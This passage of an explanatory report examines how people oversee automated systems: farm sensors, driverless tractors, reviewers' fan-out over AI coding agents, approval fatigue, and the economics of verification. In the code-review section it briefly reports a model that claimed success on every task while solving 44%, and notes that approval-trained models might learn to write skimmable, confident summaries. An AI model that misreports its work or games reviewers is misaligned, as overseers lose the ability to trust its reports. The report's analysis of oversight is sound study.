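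How a case is defined matters as much. Only 9% of the Dutch alerts were for clinical mastitis, but 40% were for mastitis of some kind. Whether an alert for a subclinical case is a false alarm depends on what the farmer would do about it. A severely ill cow needs treatment within hours, while a mild case may clear up under observation, so a single alert for "mastitis" doesn't suit either case well.

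Sensors don't record some of what a farmer used to notice. Someone who brings the cows in twice a day sees which ones limp, hang back or have stopped eating, and may notice that a cow looks wrong without being able to explain why. A milking robot can't measure the milk of a cow that doesn't come to it. The software can list her as overdue, but Bausewein and colleagues had to exclude cows that had gone more than a day without milking, so their accuracy figures don't cover some of the animals a farmer should worry about most.

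Farmers also depend on the manufacturer to learn how well the system works. The usual list shows only the cows the software flagged, so Bausewein and colleagues needed records of the whole herd to count the cows it had missed, and the manufacturers had to help them produce these. In the German study, the sensor data went to the manufacturer's cloud, and the company kept its method for generating alerts secret. The share of alerts that proved right ranged from 0% to 100% across the nine farms. Some of this variation is chance, since one farm had only three alerts, but neither the farmers nor the researchers could examine the software to look for other causes. A farmer can overrule any alert and, with some brands, change the limits, but only the manufacturer can fix a faulty detection method.

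### Machines in the field

Crop farmers now use maps to check fields they used to walk. A combine harvester with a flow sensor and satellite positioning records how much grain it collects at each spot, and software turns the readings into a yield map. Drones and satellites photograph the crop as it grows. A map can show that one corner of a field is doing badly, but somebody usually has to walk there to learn whether the cause is wet soil, insects or a blocked seeder. The yield map also comes after the harvest, too late to save that year's crop.

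An autonomous tractor must also measure its surroundings. It typically follows a route using satellite positioning, stays within a virtual boundary, and detects obstacles with cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light). When something blocks its way, it stops and alerts a supervisor, much as Toyoda's loom stopped when a thread broke.

How many machines one person can supervise depends mostly on how often the machines stop and how far away the person is. Suppose six machines each stop once every three hours. If the supervisor can check the camera image and restart a machine in five minutes, the stops take up ten minutes of every hour. If each stop requires a half-hour trip to the field, they take up the whole hour. FAO cites a study that similarly found supervising from the farm office was best only if the machines ran with relatively little trouble. FAO adds that where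 the law requires someone on site at all times, the farmer may be better off with an ordinary tractor.

The Mendocino Voice (2026) describes six robots that drive through 200 acres of organic vineyard in northern California at night, treating the vines with ultraviolet light to kill mildew. A person in the field controls the robots, but nobody rides on them.

Obstacle sensors only help with driving faults. If a lamp on one of these robots dimmed and nothing measured its output, the robot would still finish its rows on schedule, and the grower might not find out until mildew appeared weeks later. Similarly, in ordinary spraying, a strip the machine skipped shows up later as a line of weeds.

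### A tractor with nobody aboard

Section 3441(b) of California's workplace safety rules, published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, requires a farm machine moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". The operator may stand elsewhere on the vehicle only if the controls are within 10 feet, the path and anyone nearby are in view, and the vehicle is going no faster than 2 miles an hour. Hampton writes in *California to Revisit Ban on Driverless Tractors* that the operator requirement has not changed since 1977. According to the farm news service Agri-Pulse, the rule was meant to prevent rollovers and stop drivers from jumping off moving tractors.

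The rule guarantees that someone who can reach the brake is always there, but not that this person is paying attention. A remote supervisor might have better information, from several cameras and a log of every stop, but would react too slowly in an emergency. At 5 miles an hour, a tractor covers 37 feet in the five seconds that a person might need to notice a worker on a screen and press stop. The machine therefore has to detect people and brake by itself, and a regulator needs to know how reliably it does so.

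California has very little evidence on that. In 2019 the Cal/OSHA Standards Board, which writes the state's workplace safety rules, rejected a petition to change this one after Cal/OSHA, the agency that enforces them, found a "dearth of empirical study". Monarch, which made electric tractors that could run without a driver, petitioned again in 2021. In its decision, the board recorded Cal/OSHA's view that the rule covers self-driving tractors even though it doesn't mention them. The board refused again and told its staff to follow a trial that Monarch was running under a special exemption. In November 2025 Monarch filed notices laying off 97 workers.

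Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the board's advisory committee, told The Mendocino Voice that the process was at an impasse because labor unions wanted data from California farms and the existing rule made it illegal to collect. This slightly overstates the restriction, since companies can apply for an exemption, as Monarch did. Cal/OSHA also clarified in 2024 that driverless machines may run where no workers are in the danger zone, but running a tractor in an empty field produces no data on how it behaves around people.

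The advisory committee found almost no injury data from anywhere, mainly because accident reports don't separate driverless tractors from ordinary ones. The data is missing even though other states should have years of experience with driverless tractors. The California Farm Bureau's *Labor Budget Trailer Bill Reprieves Sheep and Goats, Leaves Autonomous Tractors Problem* (2026) describes California as the only state that bans them.

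Better counting alone would take a long time to show whether driverless tractors are safe. Suppose the board wanted 95% confidence that they seriously injure someone less than once in a million hours. By the rule of three, it would need three million hours without a serious injury, which would take 100 tractors 30 years at 1,000 hours each per year. John Shutske, an engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who advised the committee, and other safety experts want the machines to record near misses too. Near misses are more common than injuries, so they would provide evidence much sooner if they predict injuries.

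The committee's staff laid out four options in 2025. The state could allow only light, slow robots near people, require a safety driver or nearby observer during testing, approve each machine before it is sold, or leave the rule unchanged. Growers and manufacturers objected that approvals would take years, while worker representatives wanted more information on incidents first. The manufacturers' association AEM reports in *California Advocacy* (2025) that the board declined to vote on the recommendation that November and told the committee to find a faster solution. By the end of August 2026, the board had not started writing a new rule.

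The legislature nearly acted instead. Farm employers and legislative leaders agreed on language to allow driverless farm machines across the state, but the bill that passed on August 31, 2026 left it out, apparently because labor opposed it. The compromise would have required reports on how farms used the machines, on injuries and other incidents, and on workers who lost their jobs, which would have begun to provide some of the missing data.

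## Knowledge work: how much AI output one person can review

A supervisor restarting a stopped tractor often only has to look at a camera image. When an AI agent stops, the supervisor usually has to read something, such as a change to a program, a draft contract or a question about what to do next. The number of agents one person can run depends on how long that reading takes compared with how long the agents can work alone.

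### The arithmetic of attention

Dan Olsen and colleagues at Brigham Young University worked out the basic formula in the early 2000s for people who supervise robots. Neglect time is how long a robot can work usefully before it needs a person. Interaction time is how long the person then spends on it, including the time it takes to recall what the robot was doing. The number of robots that one person can keep busy, called the fan-out, is:

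fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, one user can manage five agents at once, a fan-out of five. While the user deals with one agent, the other four are running, and the user gets back to each one just as it finishes.

Agents capable of longer runs will let each person supervise more of them only if review time grows more slowly than run length. A longer run usually produces more work to check, and if review time grows in proportion to run length, the fan-out doesn't change.

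| Length of run | Fan-out if review always takes 5 minutes | Fan-out if review takes a quarter of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 5 | 5 |
| 1 hour | 13 | 5 |
| 4 hours | 49 | 5 |

In the right-hand column, the user of a four-hour agent has an hour of review after each run. To supervise more agents, the user has to check each hour of agent work faster, and longer runs don't help with that. If an early mistake in a long task affects every later step, review may take a larger share of the run, and the fan-out would fall.

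Five is also the best case, since it assumes that agents finish in turn and that the user does nothing else. In practice, agents finish at irregular times, and work waits in a queue. Suppose a reviewer can check ten changes a day on average, and that arrivals and review times vary at random. Under the simplest queueing model, the time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is on average half a day when eight changes arrive per day, one day when nine arrive, and ten days when 9.9 arrive. If more than ten arrive per day, the backlog grows without limit.

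The software team in the earlier example needed 500 hours of review a week and could supply 360. If the team required review of every change before release, the backlog would grow by 140 hours a week. After ten weeks, it would take the team almost four weeks to clear, even with no new changes coming in. To stop the backlog from growing, the team would have to slow the agents down, review each change less carefully or release some changes without review.

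### How Anthropic's staff work with agents

In October 2026, Anthropic published a study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). It combined staff records, logs of AI use, calendars, Slack activity, surveys and measures of output with interviews of 17 employees. Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed summary in Korean, gives the study's definition of each figure.

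By August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and in the research organization they were working 19. The count covers only sessions that an employee started directly and leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes. It includes the hours of any subagents (helpers that an agent starts) and is based on a 40-hour week for each employee. At six to one, an employee who did nothing but supervise could give each hour of agent work ten minutes of attention, and at 19 to one, just over three minutes. Both are less than the 15 minutes that the agent with a fan-out of five needed.

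*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) also estimates how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote, at 250 words a minute. The weekly totals are 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who spent all 40 working hours reading would get through about 9% of their agents' output.

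Engineers may need more or less than 424 hours to oversee their agents. Much of what an agent writes is running commentary or abandoned attempts that nobody needs to read, but a reviewer may need an hour to verify twenty lines of code that take a few seconds to read. The figure shows that engineers can no longer read everything, but not how much they should read.

Employees' interactive sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for a person, and Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck. Running many agents at once can cause this. If a user opens 20 agents that each run for 20 minutes and then need 5 minutes of attention, the user gets back to each one every 100 minutes, and each agent spends 80 of those minutes waiting. Five agents would already fill the user's time, so the other 15 don't increase the amount of work reviewed.

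However, an agent would also wait 80% of the time if its user had gone to lunch or into a meeting, or no longer needed the answer, so idle time is weak evidence of a bottleneck. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A business may lose almost nothing when an agent sits idle, whereas a mill loses production when a loom does.

The interviews are better evidence that attention is scarce. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) takes its title from what one employee told the researchers. Another compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. Process plants solved part of this problem by ranking their alarms. To rank its own requests well, an agent would need information about what else its user is doing, which Hochstein argues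 current agents lack.

Employees have responded with "meta-work", which is managing agents rather than doing the task itself. Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10% to 22%, according to an automated classifier run on a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. The classifier counted planning and reviewing for other agents, building dashboards to monitor them, and writing instructions for how they should work. Some of this is oversight, but some of it just helps the agents produce more.

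To compare the quality of agent-written and human-written code, Wilmers and colleagues looked at code that the same person added to the same part of the program in the same month. They found no difference in how much was later deleted or reverted (undone). This method accounts for differences between engineers and between parts of the program, but engineers may give agents the easier tasks, and nobody reverts code because of a fault they haven't noticed. Even if agents' code is just as good, engineers made about five times as many commits (saved changes to the code) as in December 2025, so at a constant fault rate per commit they would have about five times as many faults to find.

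The study estimated how agents affect output by comparing 192 engineers who had adopted them with 74 who hadn't, and by following the same people over time. Output rose after adoption, but the engineers chose when to adopt. An engineer about to begin a large coding project has good reason to start using agents that month, and would have written more code anyway.

These figures also come from one company reporting on itself. Anthropic sells the agents and tripled in size within a year, and nobody outside can reproduce the results because it didn't publish the raw data. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces. That suggests Anthropic's staff may be an early case rather than an unusual one, but it doesn't show that employees elsewhere face the same load.

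### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed how people use Claude Code, along with nearly a million tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. The median Claude Code turn, from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. If each turn needs 30 seconds of the user's attention, the fan-out, or the number of agents one person can supervise at once, is only 2.5.

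Between October 2025 and January 2026, the turn length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people came back from the holidays with more limited tasks. Anthropic argues that models could handle more freedom than users give them, based partly on a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that models could complete much longer tasks.

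The share of sessions in which users approved everything automatically rose from about 20% for new users to more than 40% by their 750th session. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, users move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

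Experienced users may well watch differently, but the data can't rule out that they also watch less. An interruption shows that the user was paying attention, but a turn without one could mean that the user watched and approved or that nobody was looking. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often, so they could interrupt more while missing a larger share of the mistakes.

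Many interruptions were also unrelated to catching mistakes. Users stopped the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, but in 17% they did so because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had what they needed. Researchers would have to know how many errors there were to tell whether people notice them.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This pattern is what we would expect when the need for oversight falls. Because fewer interventions can be a good sign, counting them is a poor way to measure oversight.

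On the customer-built agents, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% for the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Agents partly make up for this by asking for clarification. Claude Code stopped to do so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stopped more often than users interrupted it. But an agent can only ask about problems it recognizes, and Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

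Claude made all of these classifications, and Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying conversations for privacy reasons. Their checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the real figures are probably lower. Most of the evidence comes from software, where people can run the code to see if it works. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's answer may require the same expertise as producing it.

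### Code review under load

Software teams have long used code review, in which a colleague reads an engineer's proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the program. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of 164 scholarly works and 100 records from practitioners, notes that large organizations were short of reviewers even before agents began to write code. In a program with millions of lines, neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system. The reviewer sees a short list of changed lines and may not see the riskiest decisions.

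*The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), a report by Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work, examined how AI use affects code review, using data from more than 10,000 developers. Developers on teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but the time spent in review rose by 91%, and pull requests were much larger. The queueing model predicts this for a team close to its limit.

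Faros AI also found 9% more bugs per developer, though if that holds for the same teams, bugs per pull request fell by almost half. These are correlations from 2025, when coding models were much weaker, and teams that adopt AI early may differ in other ways.

An agent's report that it has finished a task is weak evidence that the work is right. In one set of 1,750 test runs that Jarmak describes, one model submitted an answer every time, but an external check found that it had solved only 44% of the tasks. The external check compared the model's answers with a correct result, while a reviewer at work often has only the agent's account and the tests the agent chose to run.

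Changes that pass review can still have serious bugs. The blog post *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) examines one developer's logs of 51 changes that Claude had reviewed and passed. A second AI model reported a serious bug in 29 of them. One developer's logs can't show how often this happens elsewhere, and some of the reports may have been false alarms. But if even half were right, more than a quarter of the approved changes had a serious bug.

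### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Reviewers who keep up with the volume may do so by paying less attention. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users approve so many of an agent's requests that they stop looking at them closely. Operators at the Australian gas plant similarly learned to ignore alarms, but here the easiest response is to click "yes".

Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and one request in 2,000 would do real harm. A user who takes 15 seconds to read each request spends 50 minutes a day reading and sees, on average, one harmful request every ten working days, or one for every eight hours or so of reading. Approving a request without reading it almost never causes harm, so the user learns to see reading as a waste of time.

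Automation bias, a separate problem that can affect even an alert reviewer, is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or its lack of warnings, without an independent check. Seeing the agent's answer first makes the bias worse, because people tend to anchor on it before forming their own. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the fault.

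Mitchell and colleagues worry that tired reviewers could also make the agents worse. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains new models on them, the models may learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. This could happen without anyone intending it, whenever hasty approval is easier to get than careful approval.

Their remedies fall into two broad groups. Some make the reviewer think at the right moment:

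- The user writes down a judgment before seeing the agent's recommendation.
- The agent stops before a consequential action and offers several options instead of a single one to accept.
- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all of its changes together, instead of asking about each step.

Other remedies don't rely on the reviewer's judgment in the moment. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and make sure the reviewer doesn't benefit from approving the work. They can also watch for signs of fatigue, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. More directly, they can plant known errors, called canaries, and count how many the reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the best estimate is that 40% of such errors get through, though with so few canaries the true figure could be from about 20% to 64%.

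Most of these measures reduce the amount that one person can review. Reviewers need time to write down a judgment first, breaks take them away from the queue, and every canary is an extra item to check. Batch review and automatic checks of routine properties are exceptions because they can both improve attention and save time. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance.

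One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as they happen. A second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but note that a tired reviewer may not read an explanation, and that a wrong explanation can increase misplaced trust. Much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from developers' own accounts, so the size of the effect for AI agents remains uncertain. The direction of the effect is easier to believe, because factory and farm workers responded similarly to frequent false alarms.

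### Reviewing only what matters

If people can't review everything carefully, they could review only the actions with serious consequences. This looks manageable based on Anthropic's usage data, in which 0.8% of sampled tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 tool calls a day would need eight approvals, which would take 16 minutes at two minutes each.

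Anthropic's Claude Code team, which uses Claude to write about 90% of its code, already reviews its work this way. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) says the team aims to minimize human review time without increasing reversions or incidents. Every change first goes through automated tests and several AI reviewers. A classifier then rates its risk and determines how many people, if any, must approve it. The goal is at most one person per change, according to Human Coders News' *Comment l'équipe Claude Code revoit un code écrit à 90 % par Claude* (2026).

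Between June and September 2026, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, while the share it later reverted fell by more than 40%. This is the best evidence so far that a team can cut human review without an obvious loss of quality. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more changes in total. Models also improved over those months, so the review process may not be the only reason for these results.

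Reversions and incidents are also late signals. Serious failures are rare, so if reduced review let through one disastrous change in 10,000, the reversion rate would barely move, and the team would learn about the problem only when the disaster happened.

The software team example shows how much selective review can achieve with limited time. Suppose 100 of the team's 400 weekly changes affect the payment system and need two hours of review each, while the other 300 are routine and need one hour each. Reviewing them all would take 500 hours, but the team has only 360. Suppose also that the payment changes contain 80% of the serious faults, and that a reviewer finds 80% of the faults in any change that gets a full review.

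If reviewers take changes at random until their time runs out, they find 58% of the serious faults. If they take the payment changes first, they finish all of them in 200 hours and spend the other 160 on routine changes. They then find 73%. But the advantage doesn't last if the agents' output quadruples again with the same mix of work:

| Changes per week | Serious faults found, random order | Serious faults found, riskiest first |
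|---|---|---|
| 400 | 58% | 73% |
| 1,600 | 14% | 29% |

At 1,600 changes a week, the payment changes alone need 800 hours of review. Selective review now finds twice as many faults as random review, but it still misses most of them. Selecting changes by risk reduces human review per change, but the total still grows with output. A team that can only just review every change could handle 20 times the output by reviewing one change in twenty. If its output doubled about every three months, the Claude Code team's recent pace, it would reach that limit in just over a year.

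The team could stay within its 360 hours by classifying only 180 of the 1,600 changes as high-risk, which would lower the high-risk share from 25% to 11%. This would be reasonable if the work had become safer. But a manager under pressure could move the threshold even if it hadn't, and the dashboard would still show that people had reviewed every high-risk change.

Selective review keeps pace with growing AI output when something other than the agents limits the number of consequential actions. A company might use agents to prepare a thousand versions of a contract but sign only ten contracts a month, because it has only ten customers. A lawyer can read all ten, however many drafts the agents produce. This works because the lawyer can judge the final contract without knowing how the agents arrived at it.

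Software often has no final document of that kind. If one change weakens a test and another alters the code the test protected, a classifier that rates each change separately could call both harmless. A person who knew the program well might notice the combination. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the Claude Code team keeps a complete mental model of its code, and that one change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Anthropic's risk ratings for customers' agents also assess tool calls one at a time, so they can't show how the actions combine.

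Somebody also has to check the changes that the classifier lets through. Reviewers can sample them, as factories do, but the rule of three applies here too. If a team merges 10,000 such changes a month and finds no serious fault in a random sample of 300, the upper limit under the rule is still 100 serious faults a month. Lowering that limit to ten would take 3,000 reviews that find no serious fault, and each new model would require a fresh sample.

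Making each review faster also raises the fan-out. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends that agents support their work with evidence from tests. A differential test, for example, runs the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and reports where the results differ. If the agent was only supposed to reorganize the code, the reviewer can start with those differences instead of reading every line. Cutting the review of a 20-minute run from five minutes to one would raise the fan-out from 5 to 21, provided that the shorter review catches the same errors.

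## The cost of checking against the cost of automating

A reviewer who checks each run faster can supervise more agents, but the agents' work keeps getting cheaper too. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model what happens if the cost of doing work falls faster than the cost of checking it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the work people do.) They expect companies to use more and more work that nobody can afford to check. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect companies to pay for a lot of checking, because uncontrolled AI would lose them money.

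### Two costs and four zones

In the model, every task in the economy has a cost to automate, c_A:

c_A = H / (K_C × (A + K_IP))

H is the task's complexity, which depends on how many things someone would have to measure to do it well. K_C is computing power. A is public knowledge, such as published research, and K_IP is private knowledge, such as a company's own records. Doubling either computing power or total knowledge halves the cost.

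Each task also has a cost to verify, c_H:

c_H = w × t_fb / S_nm

Here w is the wage and t_fb is the feedback delay, the time until it becomes clear whether the result was right. The delay can be milliseconds for an error that stops a program from running, or years for an investment. S_nm is the checker's experience, which helps them judge a result before the outcome is known.

A company automates a task when c_A is lower than w, the cost of having a person do it. It can afford to verify the result when c_H is lower than B, the most it will pay for a check. The two conditions sort all tasks into four zones:

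| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Too expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Suppose a person costs $100 an hour and would need an hour for either of two tasks. The first task, which has a complexity of 2,000, is to fix a bug in a program that has good tests. The second, which has a complexity of 8,000, is to decide whether to invest in a start-up that will succeed or fail in five years. The checker's experience is 5, and the company will pay up to $50 for a check.

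If computing power is 2 and knowledge is 5, automating the fix costs $200 and automating the investment decision costs $800, so people do both tasks. Once computing power and knowledge each reach 10, the costs fall to $20 and $80, and machines can take over both.

The cost of verifying them hasn't changed. If it takes half an hour to verify the fix with the tests and a quick look, that costs $100 × 0.5 / 5, or $10. Five years is about 10,000 working hours, so verifying the investment costs $100 × 10,000 / 5, or $200,000.

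| | Cost to automate, before and after | Cost to verify | Zone before | Zone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code fix | $200, then $20 | $10 | Human Artisan | Safe Industrial |
| Investment | $800, then $80 | $200,000 | Pure Tacit | Runaway Risk |

The last figure looks odd, since nobody spends five years checking one decision. Catalini and colleagues justify it on the grounds that whoever approves the investment is responsible for it until the outcome is known. The single budget of $50 is harder to defend, because an investor about to commit $50 million might well pay $200,000 for a check. Giving each task its own budget would be more realistic.

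### Why the gap might widen

The model summarizes the whole economy with a few shares. The share of tasks that machines can affordably do is m_A, and the share that people can affordably verify is m_H. The verifiable share, s_v, covers the tasks that meet both conditions. The measurability gap, Δm, is the difference between the first two:

Δm = m_A − m_H

Catalini and colleagues define these shares but don't estimate them from data. They argue that m_A rises towards 100% because more computing power makes every task cheaper to automate. Computing power doesn't appear in their formula for verification, which is limited by wages, delays and human experience.

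Other forces have the same effect. When experts correct an AI system's work, their corrections become training data, which makes their field cheaper to automate. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse. Companies that automate junior work may also have fewer experienced checkers later. And experience can cost more than it saves. If a checker with twice the experience takes half as long per check but earns three times the wage, each check costs 50% more.

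Wu (2026) argued in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, a talk for a California state senator's town hall, that "if it can be measured, it can be industrialized." On this view, education and prestige don't protect a job if a machine can get quick, reliable feedback on the work.

Much of the conclusion comes from leaving computing power out of the second formula. That is hard to justify for software, because computing power can shorten a review, as it does in the differential tests that Osmani recommends. If ten times the computing power also made checking ten times cheaper, the gap might not widen at all. The omission is much easier to justify for the start-up, because no amount of computing power can show this week how the company will be doing in five years. The gap should therefore widen most where results arrive slowly.

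Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in tools that shorten the delay. They also consider using AI systems as checkers, but warn that a checker built like the system it checks may make the same mistakes.

### When skipping the check pays

A company that can't afford to check an automated system's work on a task could leave the task to a person. Catalini and colleagues think many companies will automate it anyway, because others would bear most of the harm from a mistake.

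Suppose a task costs $100 by hand and $20 with an agent. The agent gets one task in a hundred wrong, and each error does $20,000 of harm, an average of $200 per task. A $50 check on each task would catch every error, and a person doing the task would make none.

| Company's gain per task, compared with using a person | Company pays for 10% of the harm | Company pays for all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, no check | +$60 | −$120 |
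| Agent, with check | +$30 | +$30 |

A company that pays for a tenth of the harm profits most by skipping the check, although each unchecked task leaves society as a whole $120 worse off. Skipping stays more profitable until the company has to pay for a quarter of the harm.

The budget B depends on how much of the harm a company pays for. A check prevents $200 of harm on average, so it is worth $20 to a company that pays for a tenth of the harm and $200 to one that pays for all of it. At $50, the check is worth buying only for the second company. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect companies to keep hiring expert checkers in healthcare, finance and defense, where failure is expensive for the company, and to deploy unchecked work where harm is spread across many parties or appears late.

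They call the resulting harm a "Trojan Horse" externality (an externality is a cost that falls on people outside the transaction). Its size, X_A, is:

X_A = (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L_a

L_a is the amount of work that agents do. Alignment, τ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely that work matches what people intended. In this formula, s_v is the share of the agents' work that people verify, rather than the share of all tasks. If agents do 1,000 hours of work, people verify 60% of it, and alignment is 0.9, then X_A is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000, or 40 hours of work that looks right but isn't.

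Customers who can't tell checked work from unchecked work won't pay extra for it, so careful companies may lose business to careless ones. Catalini and colleagues recommend strict liability, compulsory insurance and audit trails, which would all make a company pay for more of the harm it causes. According to MIT Sloan, Catalini doubts that a rule limiting AI to assisting people would survive competitive pressure, and would rather build verification into how companies use AI.

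Skipping a check is sometimes the right choice, though. If only one task in a thousand went wrong, the average harm would be $20 per task, and a $50 check would waste money even for a company that paid for all the harm. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 0.25%. To show with 95% confidence that the agent's error rate is lower than that, a company would need about 1,200 checks that found no errors, which would cost $60,000. After that it could stop checking every task, as long as the agent and its work stayed the same.

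### What the gap leaves out

The measurability gap is the difference between two totals, so it can hide the tasks that matter most. Both totals include the Safe Industrial Zone, which cancels out, leaving the Runaway Risk Zone minus the Human Artisan Zone. The Human Artisan Zone contains the tasks that people can verify but machines can't yet do cheaply.

| Out of 100 tasks | Safe Industrial | Runaway Risk | Human Artisan | Pure Tacit | Gap |
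|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some overlap | 35 | 25 | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| No overlap | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Machines can do everything | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

In the second row, machines can affordably do half of all tasks and people can affordably verify the other half. The gap is zero, yet nobody can afford to verify any of the automated work. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the two shares can offset each other like this, and say the real risk comes from m_A − s_v, which is the Runaway Risk Zone. They keep the gap as a rough gauge because they expect it to rise with the Runaway Risk Zone as automation spreads. In the third row, where machines can do everything, the gap and the Runaway Risk Zone are equal.

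But the gap also appears in their formula for alignment, where the error matters more. Over time, alignment settles at:

τ* = T_nm / (T_nm + η × Δm)

T_nm is the share of human time spent steering and checking agents, and η is how quickly agents drift from what people want when nobody corrects them. A negative gap counts as zero. In the no-overlap economy, the gap is zero, so alignment rises to a perfect 1 and the harm disappears, even though nobody can afford to verify any of the automated work. Replacing the gap with the Runaway Risk Zone fixes this. If people spend a quarter of their time on oversight and η is 1, alignment settles at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5), or one third.

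A second difficulty is that Catalini and colleagues' claim that human verification will remain the bottleneck is partly true by definition. They limit the scarce human part of oversight to whatever nobody can yet measure. Once a check becomes measurable, such as whether a program passes a test, they count it as execution, the same category as agents' work. If engineers automated 95% of today's checks, verification would still be human work in their model, because only the other 5% would count as verification. The useful empirical question is how many hours of human checking each unit of output needs, and whether that number is falling.

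The model also assumes that agents' work adds to useful output only if it is verified. That is a strong assumption, since a correct program works whether or not anyone has checked it. As a result, the model overstates how much checking must limit growth.

### Does checking have to grow with output?

Catalini and colleagues accept that companies will have to rely on checking samples of agents' work, and warn that the share verified will fall as agents do more. But factories found that a sample's reliability depends mainly on its size, not on the share of output it covers.

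That is enough for a company that wants to limit its error *rate*. To limit the *number* of errors, it has to increase checking in proportion to output or make the agents more reliable. The right limit depends on the harm. A retailer can probably tolerate a few more mistaken refunds if it is serving many more customers, but it is much harder to accept a hundred times as many chances of a catastrophe.

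Sampling also doesn't shorten the delay before results are known. An investment firm could review a random 300 of its agents' decisions, but it would still have to wait five years to learn how they turned out. If the number of decisions doubled every year, the firm would have made 62 times as many further decisions by the time the first year's results were in. This is the strongest part of the model. A modest amount of checking can cover a great deal of output when feedback is quick, but if feedback is slow, even a perfect sampling plan comes too late to prevent much of the harm.

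### The case that companies will keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor made the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge. They predict that controlling AI will make up a growing share of human work, and point out that most jobs before the Industrial Revolution involved manual labor, while factory workers today monitor assembly lines, program robots, manage quality checks and deal with breakdowns.

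They don't expect people to approve every action. That would remove most of the benefit of automation, so the person would become a rubber stamp or the company would lose to a less careful rival. They favor controls that don't need a human decision each time:

- periodic audits, and monitoring that calls in a person when a system behaves unusually
- circuit breakers, which stop a system when it crosses a preset limit
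- "least privilege", which gives a system access only to what its task requires
- actions that people can undo

A circuit breaker works at any volume, much as Toyoda's loom stopped itself no matter how many looms the mill had. If controls like these work well, the amount of human attention needed grows only with the number of unusual events.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to bring most of this about, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense," and say regulation should fill any gaps. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively and lost its license, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla's approach has brought lawsuits, but the outcome was still unclear when they wrote.

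Four companies are a small sample, and they differed in more than their attitude to safety. The example also comes from an industry where a careless company soon faces consequences. A crash is visible at once, investigators can usually trace it to one car, and a regulator can take away the company's license. In the model's terms, the feedback delay is short and liability is high.

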